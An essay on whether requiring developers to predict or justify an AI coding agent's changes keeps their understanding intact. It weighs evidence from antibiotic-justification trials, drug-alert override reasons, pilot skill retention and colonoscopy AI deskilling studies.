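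The numbers in this example are invented. The agent makes ten changes a day, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. The two riskiest changes each day cause 60% of later problems. After a month, the developer can explain half of the changes they made predictions about, but only 5% of the others. Clicking on permission prompts doesn't help them explain more, because the prompts are about commands, not the design of the feature.

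| After a month (invented numbers) | Sixty clicks a day | Two predictions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the developer can explain | 10 of 200 | 28 of 200 |
| Chance that they can explain the change behind the next problem | 5% | 32% |

The 32% is the sum of two cases. Six in ten problems come from changes with a prediction, and the developer can explain half of those (0.6 × 50% = 30%). The other four in ten come from changes without one, and the developer can explain 5% of those (0.4 × 5% = 2%).

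Removing permission prompts could let through dangerous commands that a person would have stopped. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how many. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, testers refused only 6 that the automatic check would have allowed, so adding human approval to the check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Without an automatic check, removing the prompts would let through all of the 13.6% that testers refused, so the developer might do better to keep prompts for commands that delete data or send it elsewhere.

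How much the predictions help depends heavily on which changes the developer chooses. If the developer can't tell which ones are risky and picks two of the ten at random, the chance of being able to explain the next problem falls from 32% to 14%. A newcomer to the shop's code might well have this difficulty, and could ask a colleague or the agent which changes affect money.

The chance depends even more on how much the developer remembers. If after a month they can explain only a tenth of the predicted changes, instead of half, the chance is 8%, barely better than with the clicks. They might then get more from spending the ten minutes on test orders.

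## Long-run evidence from medicine and aviation

Most of the experiments with AI tools ended within days, too soon for people to form a habit or lose a skill. Doctors and pilots have worked with prompts, alerts and automation for much longer.

### A written reason for every unneeded antibiotic

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them for colds and flu. In a randomized trial published in 2016, Meeker and colleagues tested whether having to write down a reason would discourage this. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and lasted 18 months. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for an illness it wouldn't help, the software displayed a box for a justification in the clinician's own words. This text was added to the patient's record,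 or "no justification given" if the clinician left the box empty. Neither was added if the clinician cancelled the prescription.

The trial also tested a list of alternative treatments and a monthly email comparing clinicians with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unneeded antibiotics. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to some combination of the three measures or to none.

When clinicians had to justify their prescriptions, unneeded ones fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. The rate also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, perhaps because all the clinicians had been trained on the guidelines and knew they were in a study. The justification requirement therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 18-point fall.

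The researchers then stopped all the interventions. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the same practices for another year, covering 7,489 visits.

| Visits with an unneeded antibiotic | When the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| No measure (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 4.8% | 6.3% |

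The justification group's lead over the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6, a difference that could be due to chance, while the comparison group's lead shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5. These simple differences are only a rough guide because many practices had more than one measure, but the adjusted analysis also found a reliable difference only for comparison with colleagues. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

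The effect of feedback that compares people with their colleagues can also wear off. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, 29 practices cut antibiotic prescribing from 35.2% to 23.0% of visits with a training session and feedback of this kind. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, the rate was 28.9%, so about half of the improvement was lost. Linder, quoted in USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, suggests that clinics might keep such measures permanently.

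The best field trial of forced articulation found a large effect that mostly disappeared once the requirement ended. But the trial is a weaker test of articulation than it looks, because the easiest way to avoid writing a justification was not to prescribe. The requirement seems to have worked mainly by making bad decisions slightly embarrassing, and clinicians who responded to it had almost nothing to write. There were about 30 relevant visits per clinician in the follow-up year. At that rate, someone who prescribed unneeded antibiotics in 5% of visits would write only one or two justifications a year.

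The trial was also meant to change clinicians' behaviour rather than teach them. Its protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, argues that education may achieve little if clinicians already know the guidelines. The follow-up counted prescriptions, and a clinician who went back to prescribing antibiotics for colds may still have remembered why they don't help. Similarly, if the shop's developer had to write a reason for releasing any change without a test refund, they would probably run more test refunds for as long as the rule lasted, but we can't tell from this trial whether they would understand the refund code any better.

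### How a reason becomes a formality

Hospital software also prompts doctors for a reason when they override a drug alert, a warning that a prescription may be a duplicate, interact with another drug or trigger an allergy. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined two and a half years of these alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 95.2% of the 4.4 million alerts, or about 4,500 a day. For each override, they had to pick a reason from a menu and could then explain it in their own words in a text box.

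Doctors most often chose the menu option "Physician Approved Override" (43% of the time), which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert. Another 38% of the time, they chose "No Overridden Reason Selected". They typed something in the box for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand came with readable words, and some of those, such as "DR DECISOON", explained little.

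Other hospitals and clinics show the same pattern. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts in primary care and found that the most common reason was "will monitor as recommended" (44%). Clinicians chose "other" 98 times but explained themselves only 18 times. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* also found that the most common reason was a promise to monitor the patient, with free text in 0.6% of cases. Some of these clinicians no doubt did monitor their patients, but the menu gives no way to distinguish them from those who clicked the first plausible option.

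Doctors were often right to override, though, and one who typed "Gjgfh" in the box may still have thought carefully about the patient. Two pharmacists reviewed 307 of the Saudi overrides and judged 79% appropriate. That figure isn't an estimate for all 4.2 million, because the sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, while four-fifths of all alerts were about duplicate drugs. For new drug allergies, only 43% of the overrides were appropriate. In the primary-care study, 32% of overrides were inappropriate, and some of these put patients at risk of seizures or a sharp drop in blood pressure. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found rates of appropriate overrides from 29% to 100%.

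The number of alerts probably explains much of this. The Saudi system produced more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient. According to *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, doctors overrode about 50% of allergy alerts in 1995, 80% in 2002 and 90% in 2013. This looks like the habituation Anthropic's testers showed with permission prompts, although the mix of drugs and alerts also changed over those years.

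Rarer questions may get better answers. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure treatment for kidney patients that appeared only 1,243 times. Doctors overrode 60% of these alerts, but many of the 98 comments they left contained real reasons, such as that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor was managing the treatment.

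The antibiotic prompt was also rare, at least for clinicians who heeded it. Unlike the drug alerts, it concerned a decision that was nearly always wrong, and colleagues could read the answer under the clinician's name. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children's medicine, found that accountability and feedback reduced unneeded prescribing more consistently than digital prompts alone. None of these studies varied rarity and accountability separately, so it's hard to say which matters more. If an agent asks the shop's developer to justify all ten of its changes every day and nobody reads the answers, we should expect answers like "Gjgfh".

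### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

Pilots have supervised automation for decades, and many learned to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and calculates each turn and descent. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated.

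The 16 pilots had retained their hand-eye skills well. They could still read the instruments and control the aircraft with few serious errors, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off.

The pilots found the mental work of flying much harder. Without the flight management computer, they had to track their position and decide what to do next. Only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. The pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, comparing it with their position and acting in time.

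Saying things aloud didn't keep the pilots from making mistakes. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. When the researchers blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading was wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off four times or more.

Pilots with a larger share of unrelated thoughts tended to make more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and get more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots maintain their skills by using the time automation frees up to follow the flight, while others let their thoughts drift and lose those skills.

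With only 16 pilots, these correlations are imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8 and the second from 0.4 to 0.9. Distraction while flying might also explain them, since a pilot whose mind is elsewhere can miss a turn even if their skills are perfect. Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the claim that their skills faded is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because in a 1971 experiment Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments, tested them again after four months without flying, and found the same split between hand-eye and mental skills.

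Airlines already require something close to the prediction step proposed for AI agents. When the flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to check it with a rough calculation of their own. Casner and colleagues didn't record how often pilots do this on ordinary flights, so it's unclear whether the checks do little for navigation skill or pilots skip them. Neither possibility is encouraging for a developer who is supposed to predict an agent's changes every day for years.

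### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The most widely discussed evidence on AI and professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies how doctors perform without the AI once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

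The 19 doctors, who averaged nearly 28 years of experience, had found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This was a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The study had no centres without AI for comparison. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high autumn rates were due to chance.

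The most puzzling result is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is better than their unaided rate at the time but below their rate before AI was introduced. Either exposure to AI made them worse even when it was helping, or the patients and workload had changed in ways the adjustment missed. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

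*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal. Two other studies suggest that the effect is temporary or does not occur everywhere. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

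| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | Without AI, on days between AI days | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | – | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | – | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*The Polish study counted adenomas, the Norwegian one any polyp of at least 5 mm.*

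The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, and neither group was reliably better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so they don't rule out a moderate loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that any loss may disappear once they stop using it. If so, they may have been concentrating less, as Budzyń and colleagues are inclined to think, and probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Three months is a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built up over decades.

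That doesn't explain the result of *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), in which doctors also alternated. One centre put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 letter, the same researchers accept that studies of deskilling have differed too much in length, population and method to support firm conclusions.

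### Practice instead of explanation

The main alternative to making people explain the work is to make them do some of it. Bainbridge recommended this for plant operators, and Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of it in 1996. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine task and occasionally failed. All of them were bad at noticing the failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After handing it back to the automated system, they noticed more failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

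This shows that a spell of manual work can restore attention within a session, but it is less certain whether it preserves skill over years. Mengelkoch and colleagues concluded that mental skills need frequent practice however well people first learn them, and flying rules reflect this. Casner and colleagues describe rules that let pilots fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but let them fly on instruments after a gap of only six months. Yet pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the failures in the simulator. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for others.

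The colonoscopy studies also offer evidence about unaided practice. The doctors in Poland still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. That is far more manual work than any company would ask of a developer with an agent, yet their detection rate may still have fallen. The doctors in the three-year study had a similar mix of aided and unaided examinations, and their detection rate held steady. Neither study included doctors who used AI for every patient, so we can't tell how much the unaided examinations protected the doctors' skills.

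Practice and articulation also protect different things. If the shop's developer builds one small feature a month by hand, they keep up the skill of tracing a payment through the code. They also read a good deal of the surrounding code and might come across the old refund function, but they learn little about the other 199 changes that month. Writing two predictions a day, at the ten minutes a day assumed earlier, takes three hours and twenty minutes a month, which may be about as long as building one small feature. In that time the developer can learn a little about forty risky changes or learn one part of the shop's code thoroughly. I expect the predictions to help more when something breaks in one of those forty changes, and the practice to help more when something breaks elsewhere.

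### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Like cockpit automation, AI agents are usually right, so the person watching has little reason to keep thinking about the work. This is the similarity that matters most to Casner and colleagues. Agents can also prompt people for a response as often as hospital software does. For both reasons, the failures seen in aviation and medicine could also occur with agents.

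But a doctor can forget the details of a colonoscopy once it's over and needs only the skill for the next one. Software accumulates, so a discount rule written in March can cause wrong refunds in June. Evidence from endoscopists and pilots can therefore show a lot about whether skill survives, but almost nothing about whether people remember why a particular piece of work was done a certain way, which is what articulation is mainly supposed to preserve.

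The amount of delegation also differs. The AI in the colonoscopy studies only marked spots on a screen while the doctor did everything else, whereas a coding agent may do the whole job. Developers who delegate that much could lose more skill than the Polish doctors did. But they can ask the agent to explain its code, which pilots in 2014 couldn't do with a flight computer.

Casner's pilots had also learned to fly by hand before they stopped doing it, and the researchers warn that their results may not hold if airlines cut back that training. Many developers who start work now will have used agents from the beginning, so the main risk for them may be never acquiring the skill rather than losing it.

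The Polish centres could notice a possible decline within three months because they routinely record how often doctors find adenomas, with and without AI. Few software teams keep a comparable record of what their developers can do or explain unaided. They could easily start one by having developers work without the agent for an occasional day, which would also give the developers some practice.
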